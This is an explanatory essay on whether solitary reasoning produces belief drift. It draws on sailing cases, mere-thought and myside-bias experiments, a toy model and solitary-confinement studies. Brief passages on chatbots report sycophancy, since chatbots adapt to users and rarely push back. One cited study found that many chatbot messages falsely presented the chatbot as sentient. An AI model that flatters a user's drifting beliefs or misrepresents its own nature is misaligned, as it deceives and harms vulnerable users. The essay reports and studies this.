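# Do people who reason alone drift into strange beliefs, and what should an AI reflection partner do about it?

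## What is belief drift, and how could one show that isolation causes it?

Belief drift occurs when a person's beliefs move away from what the evidence supports over many steps of reasoning, while their confidence holds steady or rises. People often attribute it to isolation. On this account, a hermit develops a private cosmology, or an amateur comes to believe he has refuted relativity, because nobody was around to object. Psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers have studied parts of this idea, mostly under other names. Chatbot researchers have recently begun studying it too, because a chatbot can talk with someone for months and rarely disagree.

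Donald Crowhurst, an English electronics engineer who had never sailed the open ocean, is a well-documented case. On 31 October 1968 he set off in a solo, non-stop race around the world. According to Maclean's, in *Donald Crowhurst's disastrous race around the globe*, he never left the Atlantic. He radioed false positions, kept a second, invented set of coordinates, and at one point sent nothing for nearly three months. He filled his notes with formulas meant to capture universal truths about life and with furious arguments against Einstein. In June 1969, with his boat adrift in the Sargasso Sea, he began a 25,000-word treatise on free will, physics, God and whether the soul could be freed from the body. His last entry is dated 1 July, and nine days later a mail ship found the boat with nobody on board.

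Crowhurst was alone for eight months, but he also had other troubles, any of which might have led him to write the treatise even if he had been surrounded by people. His contract with his sponsor would have bankrupted him if he withdrew, and he had mortgaged the family home. A rival, Nigel Tetley, wrecked his own boat trying to stay ahead of the progress Crowhurst was falsely reporting. Crowhurst's son Simon speaks of mental illness.

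Robin Knox-Johnston, who won the same race, spent 313 days alone, about ten weeks longer than Crowhurst. A psychiatrist examined him before and after and, according to Holm's *The Circumnavigators*, found him "distressingly normal" both times. But Knox-Johnston was also a professional seaman who had a sound boat and nothing to hide, so comparing the two men can't show whether solitude contributed to Crowhurst's strange beliefs. It does show that a long time alone isn't enough by itself to produce them.

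### Drift, error, originality and delusion

Belief drift requires a chain of reasoning, whereas an ordinary mistake usually takes one step, as when someone misreads a timetable, misses the train and learns the right time. Even careful people can drift. Suppose each step of an argument has a 95 percent chance of being sound and the mistakes are independent. After 20 steps, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. A person who still feels 95 percent sure of the conclusion, with nothing else to support it, has drifted even though no single step was foolish.

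Some recent work on chatbots defines drift differently. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline, towards a state that the person would not typically reach alone. That would also cover a student who slowly learns calculus from a tutor. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) uses Morrin and colleagues' term "epistemic drift", which means a weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge. That could also cover a scientist who is right ten years before everyone else. Defining drift relative to the evidence avoids both problems, but it requires saying what the evidence supports, which is often what is in dispute.

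The closest definition of belief drift is in *BeliefShift* (2026), a proposed test of how AI agents handle users' changing opinions. It distinguishes revision, which is change caused by new evidence, from drift, which is change caused by the model's repeated nudging. The two can look identical from outside. A lone thinker has no model to nudge them, but we can still ask whether they changed their mind because of something new or only because they went over the same thoughts again.

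An idiosyncratic belief is one that almost nobody else with the same evidence holds. It may be true or false, and a person can reach it by good reasoning rather than drift. People can also drift into beliefs that millions share. The case of Bernard Moitessier, a third sailor in the Golden Globe race, shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone has drifted. In March 1969 he had rounded Cape Horn and was almost certain to win, but he turned east and started around the world again. "Do not think I am mad," he wrote in his log. His wife told reporters that months of solitude had temporarily unnerved him, whereas Holm considers the decision completely logical for a man so attached to the sea. Hardly anyone else would have chosen the ocean over the prize, but it's difficult to name a fact that Moitessier got wrong. Telling discovery from drift requires testing the idea itself, not counting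 how many people agree with it.

The DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, describes delusion in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) compares. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person maintains despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. It excludes beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts. Elsewhere, the current edition describes delusions only as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence."

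Philosophers have criticized the longer wording for years. One problem is that a delusion can be true, as when a man has the delusion that his wife is unfaithful and happens to be right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that it is unclear why sharing a belief should stop it from being a delusion, and that the exemption for culture rules out group delusions by definition. The shorter wording avoids both problems because it doesn't require a delusion to be false or unpopular, which also makes it more useful for studying isolation.

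On that wording, delusion is a state a belief can be in, while drift is a process by which beliefs change. Drift may stop well before it becomes delusion. Plenty of people with strange theories might give them up at the first serious objection, if somebody made one. Some delusions also seem to arise without a long drift. A man with Capgras delusion might believe that an impostor has replaced his wife, and many researchers trace this to an abrupt loss of the feeling that normally comes with seeing a familiar face. We can't tell from Crowhurst's notebooks whether his final beliefs had become fixed enough to count as delusions, because nobody was on board to argue with him.

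### Three kinds of isolation

"Alone" covers at least three situations, and evidence about one may say little about the others.

Physical and sensory isolation means being cut off from other people's presence, and sometimes from most sights and sounds. Prisoners in solitary confinement experience it. Researchers have also created it in experiments, as Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) did for the US Army in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*.

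Social isolation means having few relationships, so a person can be socially isolated on a crowded street. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships are inadequate, and people with many friends can feel it.

Epistemic isolation is a lack of corrective contact, which means contact with people, tests or events that can show a belief is wrong, and that the person heeds when they do. Someone can be isolated in this sense while surrounded by people, if those people agree, don't understand the subject, or belong to a group whose opinion the person has already dismissed. A lone reasoner is anyone who is isolated in this way.

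The sailors make the difference clearer. Knox-Johnston was physically alone, but his experience at sea constantly corrected his beliefs, since a mistake about his position could put him on the rocks. Crowhurst did hear from other people, including his press agent, who cabled that 100,000 people would welcome him home. But they were cheering a voyage he had invented, so their messages couldn't correct him about anything that mattered. Nor could anything he met at sea show him an error in his treatise on the soul.

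*Rethinking AI Psychosis* draws a similar contrast for chatbot users. Friends, family and clinicians may question a strange idea and push back on it, while a chatbot may adapt to the user's tone and story. The paper proposes this as a mechanism, but no measurements support it yet.

Measurement is generally a weak point in this research. *Cognitive processes and pathways between social isolation, loneliness, and paranoia* (Misiak, 2025) surveyed 3,275 people in Poland twice, six to seven months apart, and scored social isolation and loneliness separately. Loneliness directly predicted later "ideas of reference", a mild form of paranoid thinking in which unrelated events seem to be about oneself. Social isolation predicted them only through loneliness. But the isolation questionnaire counts the relatives and friends whom a person hears from monthly, can confide in or can call on for help. It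 doesn't measure whether any of them ever disagrees with the person, so someone with six devoted followers would score as well connected.

### Who gets counted

Most of the evidence on lone thinkers comes from case histories, which people write about those who went wrong in interesting ways. A retired engineer who spent ten years alone on a theory of gravity, then found the error and gave it up, leaves no record, and neither do people who stayed sensible throughout. Those who turned out to be right may get biographies, but historians treat them as examples of genius, and nobody counts them as cases of solitary thinking.

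Suppose a researcher collects 100 known cranks from a population of 1,000 amateur theorists and finds that 80 of the cranks work alone. To tell whether cranks are more likely than the other theorists to work alone, the researcher also needs to know how many of the other 900 do.

| Share of all amateur theorists who work alone | Cranks among those alone | Cranks among those with company |
|---|---|---|
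| 50% | 80 of 500 (16%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| 80% | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 90% | 80 of 900 (9%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Finding that 80 of 100 cranks work alone is no evidence that solitude leads to strange beliefs if 80 percent of all amateur theorists also work alone. If 90 percent of them do, the same finding suggests that solitude protects people.

The known cranks may also be unrepresentative of cranks in general. Those who belong to a club already have an audience, so they may write to fewer professors and go unnoticed more often. Suppose researchers hear of half the lone cranks but only a quarter of the sociable ones. The 80 known lone cranks then represent 160, the 20 known sociable ones represent 80, and the true rates in the middle row of the table become 20 percent for loners and 40 percent for people with company. These figures are also invented, but nobody can rule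 out something like them without knowing how researchers found the cranks.

Research on chatbots has the same problem. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. This is a reasonable way to learn what such conversations look like, but it can't show how they differ from others. In these logs, 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, but to know whether that contributed to the harm, one would need the same figure for heavy users who were not harmed. Moore and colleagues say they intended their categories to describe their participants, without assuming that the behavior is unique to delusional conversations.

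### Which came first

Even if loners did hold more strange beliefs than other people, that would not show that isolation caused the beliefs, because strange beliefs also drive people away. A man who talks only about his refutation of Einstein will lose friends, and a biographer who arrives 20 years later may not be able to tell whether the belief or the isolation came first. Clinical delusions can have the same effect, as some people with delusions of persecution stop speaking to their families.

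The best data on this question concern conspiracy beliefs, because researchers have followed large groups of believers over time, which nobody has done for cranks. Conspiracy beliefs are an imperfect stand-in for drift, since they are common, sometimes true, and often adopted from other people.

*Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* (Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues, 2024) used a survey that followed 2,215 Norwegians from 1992 to 2020. People who were lonelier as teenagers, or whose loneliness grew over the years, held a more conspiratorial outlook in their forties. The associations were small, with standardized coefficients of 0.11 and 0.17. One explanation the researchers offer is that lonely people lack the social feedback that could correct a developing view, which is the mechanism at issue here. But they didn't measure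 feedback. They also had no measure of conspiratorial thinking from 1992, so suspicion may have made some teenagers lonely, rather than the other way round.

*Owners of a conspiratorial heart* (Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues, 2025) tested both whether loneliness feeds conspiracy belief and whether belief causes loneliness. Its two studies, with 1,604 and 1,502 people, measured loneliness and conspiracy belief repeatedly during the pandemic. The statistical model separated each person's long-run average on each measure from the ups and downs around it. If loneliness feeds conspiracy belief, people's belief should rise after a period when they are lonelier than usual for them, and if belief causes loneliness, the order should be the reverse. People who were lonelier on average did believe more, but changes in one did not predict later changes in the other, in either direction.

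That looks more like a stable difference between people than a process, though the result has two weaknesses. In the first study, the people most inclined to conspiracy thinking were more likely to drop out after the first round. The sample was also only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so a small one could have gone undetected.

Misiak, by contrast, found that loneliness and ideas of reference each predicted the other, with no significant difference in strength. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because Misiak had only two rounds of measurement. Separating a person's average from the fluctuations around it takes at least three, so lasting differences between people could be mistaken for loneliness and ideas of reference influencing each other over time. Or paranoia may behave differently from belief in conspiracies.

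A third factor could also produce both the isolation and the belief. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues list personality, paranoid tendencies and economic deprivation among the candidates, and Crowhurst's looming ruin is another.

### What better evidence looks like

Research on solitary confinement has faced all of these problems, and its standards carry over well. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of psychological effects and deaths among isolated prisoners. It included only studies that compared these prisoners with the general prison population and measured effects after exposure, to avoid confusing the effects of isolation with whatever had led to it. It also excluded studies of prisoners who had volunteered for isolation. Of 2,383 records, 13 studies were included. The review graded each study from very low (backward-looking, small, no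 control for other causes) to high (forward-looking, large, other causes controlled).

Excluding people who chose isolation would rule out most of the famous cases, because hermits, philosophers and amateur theorists nearly all chose their solitude.

For belief drift, the grades run roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

- A case history, which can show that something happened and suggest how.
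- A count of cases with no comparison group, like the 80 cranks. It adds numbers but hardly any strength.
- A comparison of isolated people with similar people who are not isolated, at one point in time. This deals with the missing denominator and leaves the direction open.
- Repeated measurement of the same people, starting before the isolation and controlling for other causes. It can show which came first, though a hidden third factor may survive.
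- Random assignment to isolation or company, with beliefs measured before and after. Chance decides who is alone, so neither temperament nor earlier beliefs can explain a difference between the groups, provided they are large enough.

Random assignment has its own weakness, which is that the dose of loneliness may be too small. Bertlich and colleagues describe an experiment by Jolley and colleagues in which randomly chosen participants recalled a lonely time in their lives. They felt lonelier, but they didn't believe more in conspiracy theories. The manipulation may have been too weak, or loneliness may have to last much longer to have an effect. Misiak, however, cites experiments in which recalling loneliness did raise paranoia. A few minutes of remembering is very different from eight months in the Atlantic, and drift by definition takes many steps.

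An experiment to test drift directly would give all participants the same hard question and documents, then randomly assign them to think about the question for several weeks alone, with an agreeable partner, or with a partner who objects. Judges who didn't know the assignments would compare each person's conclusions and confidence, before and after those weeks, with what the documents support. If people with agreeable partners drifted as far as those who thought alone, the lack of objections would explain the drift better than the lack of company.

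An AI reflection partner is an AI that someone uses over time to think through beliefs, values or theories. It could fill either of those partner roles. People already use AI in related ways. In surveys that Moore and colleagues cite, 16 percent of US adults have turned to it for companionship, and 24 percent have used chatbots for mental health.

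## What does thinking alone do to a belief?

When people think about something with no new information and nobody to respond to them, their opinions tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists have often studied this, though usually over minutes rather than weeks. Abraham Tesser, a social psychologist at the University of Georgia, worked on it from the early 1970s, and researchers now call it the mere-thought effect.

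### Ninety seconds of thought

In an early experiment, Sadler and Tesser (1973) played each participant a recording of a supposed partner who either complimented or criticized them. The researchers then let some participants think about the partner and distracted the others. *Structure on Attitude Polarization* (Gladding, 2008) reports that those who had time to think liked the complimentary partner more, and the critical partner less, than the distracted participants did.

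Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, tested whether thinking about fictional people changed how much students liked them. Each person was described on an index card in four or eight adjectives, and 64 students rated how much they liked these people, from −7 to +7. For each student, the researchers picked four cards describing people the student had moderately liked or disliked. The student looked at a card again, gave it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in a general-information quiz, then rated the person again.

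When people thought, about 67 of their 128 ratings (52 percent) became more extreme, compared with about 50 of 128 (39 percent) when they were distracted. Thinking made opinions more likely to shift towards an extreme, but nearly half still stayed the same or softened.

The difference came almost entirely from the cards with four adjectives. Ratings for those cards became more extreme by an average of 0.53 points after thought, and moved back towards neutral by 0.34 points after distraction. Thinking made no difference with eight adjectives. Tesser and Cowan explain this by saying that beliefs suggest other beliefs. Someone who hears that a stranger is warm and honest will guess that she is generous too, and a short description leaves more room for guesses. But when the students listed their thoughts about each person, the lists looked the same whether they had been thinking or doing the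 quiz. The researchers suspect that the students, who had no time limit, came up with new thoughts while writing. That may be right, but the experiment did not directly show that the earlier thinking had produced extra thoughts.

More time usually strengthens the effect, up to a point. Tesser and Conlee (1975) found that polarization increased steadily between 30 and 90 seconds of thought, and increased more between 90 and 180. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) found that the effect reverses when people have too much time. They struggle to come up with further thoughts, which seems to lower their confidence in the ones they have. So we can't estimate the effect of months of thought by scaling up the effect of 90 seconds.

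Confidence also depends on where people think an idea came from. In *Where Did This Thought Come From?*, researchers led participants to believe that their thoughts about a topic came either from themselves or from an outside source. Participants relied more on thoughts they believed were their own. Someone who thinks alone for months will believe that nearly all their thoughts are their own.

The effect is weaker when people can see what they're thinking about. In Tesser (1976), people thought about paintings with or without pictures of them in the room. Opinions polarized less with the pictures there, but still more than among distracted participants. Gladding attributes the difference to people being able to check their thoughts against the thing itself. But much of what lone thinkers theorize about, such as God or the origin of the universe, can't be put in front of them.

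The effect of thinking alone also depends on temperament. Clarkson, Valente and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information*, found that people who fear being wrong spend more of their thinking time on points against their own view. Whether this softened or hardened their opinion depended on how confident they were in their thoughts.

People may also think their way towards an opinion they would like to have. In *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2022) had students read an interview with a politician and list three good and three bad things about her. The students then learned that her politics either matched or opposed their own, and rated both how much they liked her and how much they wanted to. After that, they got no new information and only reread their six thoughts, rating how likeable, certain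 and clear each one was. Across five datasets with various procedures, the attitude people wanted to have predicted the direction in which their actual attitude then changed.

In all of these experiments, the thinkers and the distracted participants had nobody to argue with and differed only in whether they thought about the subject. So the results show that thought can polarize an opinion when nobody objects, but not how much an objector would have helped. There is also no correct rating of how likeable a person described on an index card is, and a more extreme rating could be reasonable if the student had worked out something the adjectives implied.

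### How a guess becomes a memory

In his Texas Christian University dissertation, *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, Lu (2015) tested whether students would become more hostile to a group just by guessing what else might be true of it. He wanted to know how "lone wolf" attackers could come to hate people they knew little about.

He told 115 undergraduates that a foreign school, "XYZ University", hoped to become a sister school of theirs. They read 12 observations about its students, supposedly from visitors. Nine were moderately negative, such as "They are impulsive to a fault", and three were moderately positive. Sixty participants then rated how likely the foreign students were to have 12 other, more extreme traits, six very positive and six very negative. The other 55 solved algebra problems.

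The guessers' average attitude towards the foreign students was −2.67 on a scale from −5 to +5, and the algebra group's was −1.91. The standardized difference, *d*, was 0.41. If we picked one person at random from each group, the guesser would have the lower opinion about 61 percent of the time.

Participants then took a memory test, judging which of 48 traits had been among the original observations. For each person, Lu counted the very negative traits from the guessing list that they wrongly remembered as observations, and subtracted the number of very positive ones. The guessers averaged 1.58 and the algebra group −0.11, a large difference (*d* = 1.07). Prior exposure alone doesn't explain the difference, because the guessers had seen as many very positive traits as very negative ones. They had also rated the negative ones as much more likely. After Lu controlled for the memory errors,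 guessing had no detectable effect of its own on attitudes.

He proposes that a person learns something mildly bad, guesses something worse that fits, forgets that it was a guess, and later counts it as evidence. Psychologists call this forgetting a source-monitoring error. It is closer to belief drift than a change in liking is, because what participants remember reading can be checked against the list of 12 observations.

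In a second study, 117 undergraduates guessed or did algebra, then listed whatever came to mind about the foreign students instead of taking the memory test. They also rated how good or bad each thought made them feel. These ratings averaged −2.08 for the guessers and −0.81 for the algebra group. The groups' attitudes differed by about as much as before (−2.30 against −1.56, *d* = 0.38), and the thought ratings accounted for the difference.

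I would not lean on these numbers very hard.

The effects on attitude were barely significant (*p* = 0.03 and 0.049). The acknowledgements thank an assistant whose "lucky hands conducted the successful studies", which leaves open whether others failed. Participants took the memory test after answering the attitude questions, so dislike may have caused the false memories. Lu responds by citing earlier experiments by Frye and colleagues, in which creating memory errors changed attitudes but persuading people to change their attitudes didn't create memory errors.

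Algebra is also a weak comparison, because it stops people from thinking about the group at all. *The Effects of Biased Extrapolation on Extreme Attitudes Toward Social Groups* (Glasscock, Clark and colleagues) compared guessing with reviewing the known facts, and guessing still produced more negative attitudes. *Lionizing those who Agree and Demonizing those who Disagree* extended the idea to real opinions about abortion. Participants who attributed traits to people on each side became warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than participants who wrote synonyms. Both follow-ups come from Lu's university, so the next replication would add more if it came from elsewhere.

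### Reasoning without an opponent

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) offers a theory of why solitary thought would go this way. Most psychologists have treated reasoning as a tool for improving one's own beliefs. Mercier and Sperber propose that it evolved mainly for argument, to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. Someone who wants to persuade will look for points on their own side and won't test them much, because the listener will do that. This tendency, called myside bias, works well enough between two people who disagree, but someone reasoning alone has no one else to test their points.

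Some of the evidence for lax checking comes from interviews by Deanna Kuhn and David Perkins. People thought for a few minutes about a question such as what causes children to fail at school, then defended their view to an experimenter who never challenged it. They gave shallow reasons and rarely anticipated objections. But people are able to find objections. When Kuhn and colleagues showed mock jurors a verdict different from their own, nearly all of them could find arguments against the other verdict.

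About 10 percent of people solve puzzles like the Wason selection task alone, whereas Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which 80 percent got it right in groups. The task uses cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one version, the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

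The groups' success does not seem to come simply from a clever member telling the others the answer. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, only about 41 percent of groups of five would contain a solver. The transcripts also show that most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them, and some groups reached the right answer although no member had started with it. Motivation doesn't seem to explain the success either, since paying people to get the puzzle right hardly helps.

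One person can show another that an answer to these puzzles is correct, which is usually not possible with a theory of consciousness. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups have very mixed results on other kinds of task. They also expect discussion to strengthen a shared opinion when everybody already agrees, so being in a group doesn't help unless somebody disagrees. One can accept all of these findings without accepting the evolutionary explanation. Perhaps looking for objections is hard work, and people avoid it unless somebody makes them do it.

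A more basic objection is that some myside bias may be rational. Someone with strong, well-founded beliefs should be suspicious of evidence against those beliefs. If a friend reports seeing a ghost, for example, you should doubt the report more than you doubt physics. *Reasoning about climate change* found that Americans who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking judged climate arguments by how well the arguments fit their prior beliefs, rather than by party itself. That could be sensible, but it would also protect a mistaken belief.

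A well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers only asked people how much they thought they had changed. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing and said they had become more extreme. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, later experiments found the same thing when they used reported change, but when they measured attitudes directly, people if anything moved towards the middle. More thought can also make people more critical. In *And the Next Thing You Know*, prompting about half of some 500 participants to deliberate led them to rate slippery-slope arguments as less logical (*d* = 0.30).

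*Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier and Heintz, 2013) reviews evidence that scientists, like everyone else, are biased toward what they already believe. In one experiment, Michael Mahoney sent psychologists a fake article whose results either supported or contradicted their favored theory. Confidence in the theory could justify doubting a contrary result, but the psychologists who received one also rated the presentation of the data lower, which is harder to justify. Kevin Dunbar observed laboratories at work and found that scientists tended to blame unexpected results on error and hope they would go away. In lab meetings, colleagues rejected these excuses, and the scientists had to find better explanations.

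Myside bias doesn't always lead to a false belief. In a 1913 paper, Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron, reported only 58 of his 140 observations of falling oil drops. His correct belief that a smallest charge existed guided the selection. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft started with the same belief but mistakenly gave it up because of his own measurements.

Working alone has benefits, and Isaac Newton is an awkward case for a theory that says people reason badly alone. Mercier and Heintz point out that he knew other experts would scrutinize the *Principia* and made sure its arguments were sound. He didn't intend to publish his writings on alchemy, which use vague allegories instead of mathematical proofs. The subjects differ too much to prove that expecting critics made the difference, but the comparison suggests that critics can improve a person's thinking before they read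 any of it, if the person expects them and knows roughly what they will say.

### From minutes to months

A toy model can illustrate how small pushes might add up over far more steps than these experiments allow. Let *x*(*t*) be the distance between one person's belief and the shared view after *t* steps of thought, starting from zero:

*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*) *x*(*t*) + noise

The noise is a random nudge with a standard deviation of 1, and *k* is the strength of correction. With *k* = 0.1, correction pulls the person a tenth of the way back at each step. With *k* = 0, there is no correction. With *k* = −0.05, each step moves the person 5 percent further out, roughly as the mere-thought effect might. The table gives the spread, which is the standard deviation of *x* across many such people.

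| Correction | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull back (*k* = 0.1) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| None (*k* = 0) | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Reinforcement (*k* = −0.05) | 4.0 | 36 | about 410 |

People wander even when *k* is zero, so drift doesn't require any bias. Even slight correction limits it. With *k* = 0.01, the spread would never exceed about 7, however long the person went on. After 10 steps, the results with reinforcement are much like those with no correction, which is one reason we can learn little about long solitude from short experiments. Reinforcement also magnifies early accidents. By step 100 it has multiplied the first nudge by about 125, so two people with identical habits of thought could end up far apart on opposite sides.

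The values of *k* are invented, and real opinions don't grow without limit. *Unfreezing attitudes* describes a more realistic model, in which attention polarizes an attitude. People who care little about a topic shift gradually as information comes in, while people who care a lot hold one of a few distinct positions and need more information to leave it.

Correction in the toy model pulls thinkers towards the shared view, which may be false. Suppose the truth lies 5 units away from that view. After 100 steps, about 1.5 percent of the corrected thinkers would have moved at least 5 units in the right direction, compared with 31 percent of the uncorrected ones. But another 31 percent of the uncorrected thinkers would have moved at least 5 units in the wrong direction. To do better than either group, a person needs something that pulls towards the truth, such as a test of the belief.

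### What a person can do alone

People can correct some of their errors alone. The simplest way is to keep the evidence in view, as with Tesser's paintings. Lu suggests that having the original source present might eliminate the effect of guessing, because people could see which claims came from it. He didn't test this, but it is a good argument for people to take notes that separate what they read from what they inferred.

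People can also examine why they believe something. In a 1978 experiment that Gladding describes, Tesser and colleagues asked some participants to explain their fear of public speaking and others only to think about speaking in public. Those who explained their fear were less afraid when they gave a short speech. But the experiment tested fear, and someone with an elaborate theory may gladly explain it without coming to doubt it.

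"Consider the opposite" is a more specific way to make up for the missing critic. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people judging a study to consider whether they would have rated it the same way if its results had supported the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased. It fits the finding that mock jurors could argue against a verdict once they had one to argue against. But the person still has to supply the opposing case, and someone who has worked alone for years may know only a weak version of it.

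Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that when people guessed twice at a numerical question, the average of the two guesses tended to be more accurate than either one. Averaging helped more when people waited three weeks before guessing again than when they guessed again at once. It helps because the errors in the two guesses partly cancel. If the guesses are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies the typical error by the square root of (1 + *r*)/2. This reduces the error by 29 percent if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5 percent if the correlation is 0.8.

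Averaging can't remove an error that both guesses share. If months of thought have carried someone far from the evidence, the average of two guesses made this week will still be far off. An estimate written down before those months would do more to pull the person back, but it would also do so if their thinking since then had led them to something true.

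## What happens to belief in solitary confinement and other extreme isolation?

Experiments on solitary thought usually last minutes, whereas prisons keep some people alone for months or years. A prisoner in solitary confinement typically spends 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell and sees few people except staff. If isolation alone drives people into strange beliefs, it should do so there. But solitary confinement also brings punishment, monotony and broken sleep. Most researchers have also measured how prisoners feel rather than what they believe.

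### What prisoners told clinicians

The founders of the first American penitentiaries, in the early nineteenth century, kept each prisoner alone because they expected solitude to make him reflect and reform. According to Grassian's *Psychiatric Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2006), the Philadelphia prison, which isolated people completely, appeared to have more insanity than the prison at Auburn, New York, where prisoners slept alone but worked together in strict silence. Auburn's prisoners couldn't discuss their beliefs either, so if the difference was real, company and work may have protected them even without argument or correction.

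The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian first interviewed prisoners in solitary because of a lawsuit over conditions at Walpole, a Massachusetts prison. Almost a third of them described hearing voices, and almost half had paranoid fears. They tended to play down their symptoms, though he had expected them to exaggerate. He has now evaluated more than 200 prisoners in various prisons, and he thinks the condition resembles delirium, an acute state of confusion in which people become less alert and misperceive their surroundings.

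Delirium is a poor model for belief drift because drift leaves people confident, and several of Grassian's prisoners were not. One heard noises like sticks beating men and said he was "pretty sure no one is being beaten", then added that he wasn't sure. Another suspected that the priest and Grassian were in a plot, but also said, "I doubt myself."

Grassian's account of obsessive worry is closer to drift. He says prisoners often fixate on a barely noticeable bodily sensation, which grows into a worry and finally into what they experience as a life-threatening illness. This looks like a slow version of the mere-thought effect. For *The body in isolation* (2020), Strong, Reiter and colleagues interviewed a random sample of 106 men in long-term solitary in Washington State. Concern about bodily health was the third most common significant symptom, after anxiety and depression. But some of the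 men described chronic conditions that the prison had left untreated or treated badly, so a prisoner who thinks he is ill may be right, and he has no good way to find out without a proper examination.

Paranoia is just as hard to judge. A prisoner who believes that the guards want to hurt him has not drifted if they do. Luigi and colleagues point to lawsuits that exposed physical abuse and excessive use of restraints in solitary units. A clinician who records the suspicion without checking the facts can't tell whether it is paranoid or accurate.

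The psychologist Craig Haney studied 100 prisoners at Pelican Bay, a "supermax" prison in California, and discussed such prisons in *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003). *The cruel and unusual phenomenology of solitary confinement* (Gallagher, 2014) reports that 91 percent of the prisoners Haney studied suffered from anxiety, 77 percent were chronically depressed and 70 percent felt close to an emotional breakdown. These rates are very high, but we would need the rates for similar men elsewhere in the prison system to know how much solitary confinement raised them.

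Gallagher also draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl to suggest why isolation might affect people's sense of reality. Husserl held that we experience a thing as real partly because we assume that other people could see it too. If so, a person who spends long enough without others may begin to doubt what is in front of them. That would explain why the prisoner wasn't sure about the beating, but not why someone would grow ever more certain of a theory.

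### Comparisons with other prisoners

Luigi and colleagues pooled five studies of 4,517 people. Prisoners who had been in solitary had more psychological symptoms than those who had not, by 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.29 to 0.61). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prisoner from the solitary group would have more symptoms than one from the other group about 62 percent of the time (interval 58 to 67 percent), compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. The difference is moderate, and many prisoners who had been in solitary have fewer symptoms than many who had not.

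The pooled difference for psychotic symptoms, which include hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking, was 0.35. Luigi and colleagues found four studies of these symptoms. Clinicians rated the prisoners in the two studies that found more symptoms among those in isolation, while prisoners filled in questionnaires about themselves in the two that found no difference. Prisoners may hide such symptoms, or not recognize a delusion as a symptom. Clinicians who know that a man is in solitary may also expect to find him disturbed. Luigi and colleagues caution that full psychotic disorders seem to be rare after solitary.

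Prisons also tend to isolate people who are already unwell. Luigi and colleagues argue that this can't explain the whole effect, because the pooled difference grew to 0.51 when they removed a study in which every prisoner was mentally ill. Their argument is not very convincing, because illness was least able to explain a difference between groups in the study where everyone was ill. Removing that study leaves the ones where illness could matter more. Studies that accounted for prisoners' mental health history are better evidence, and they found more self-harm after solitary.

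In some studies, the isolated prisoners didn't get worse, but the prisoners who weren't isolated got better. Isolation may therefore stop people from recovering from the shock of imprisonment, which is a real harm but not the same as driving a healthy person mad.

### The Colorado study

*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study to find little harm. The researchers followed 247 men in Colorado prisons for a year and tested them about every three months. Some went into solitary after a hearing on their behavior. Most of the comparison group had faced the same kind of hearing but returned to the general prison population, and another group lived in a psychiatric prison.

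The researchers expected the isolated men to deteriorate, but all the groups improved at first and then stayed roughly level. When the researchers classified individuals, 20 percent had improved, 7 percent had worsened and most had not changed. The isolated men had many symptoms, but they and most of the comparison groups had had them from the start.

The men had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test, so the researchers would have missed any damage done in the first few weeks. Some men also left solitary during the year and some in the comparison group entered it, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

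Grassian (2010), in *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study*, objected mainly to the questionnaires. The Colorado researchers had told the men that the study was about adjusting to prison, which gave those hoping for parole good reason to say they were adjusting well. Grassian pointed instead to the prisons' records of psychiatric emergencies. They showed 37 episodes of self-harm, psychotic symptoms and similar emergencies among 59 mentally ill men in solitary, compared with three among 33 mentally ill men in the general population. He calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times.

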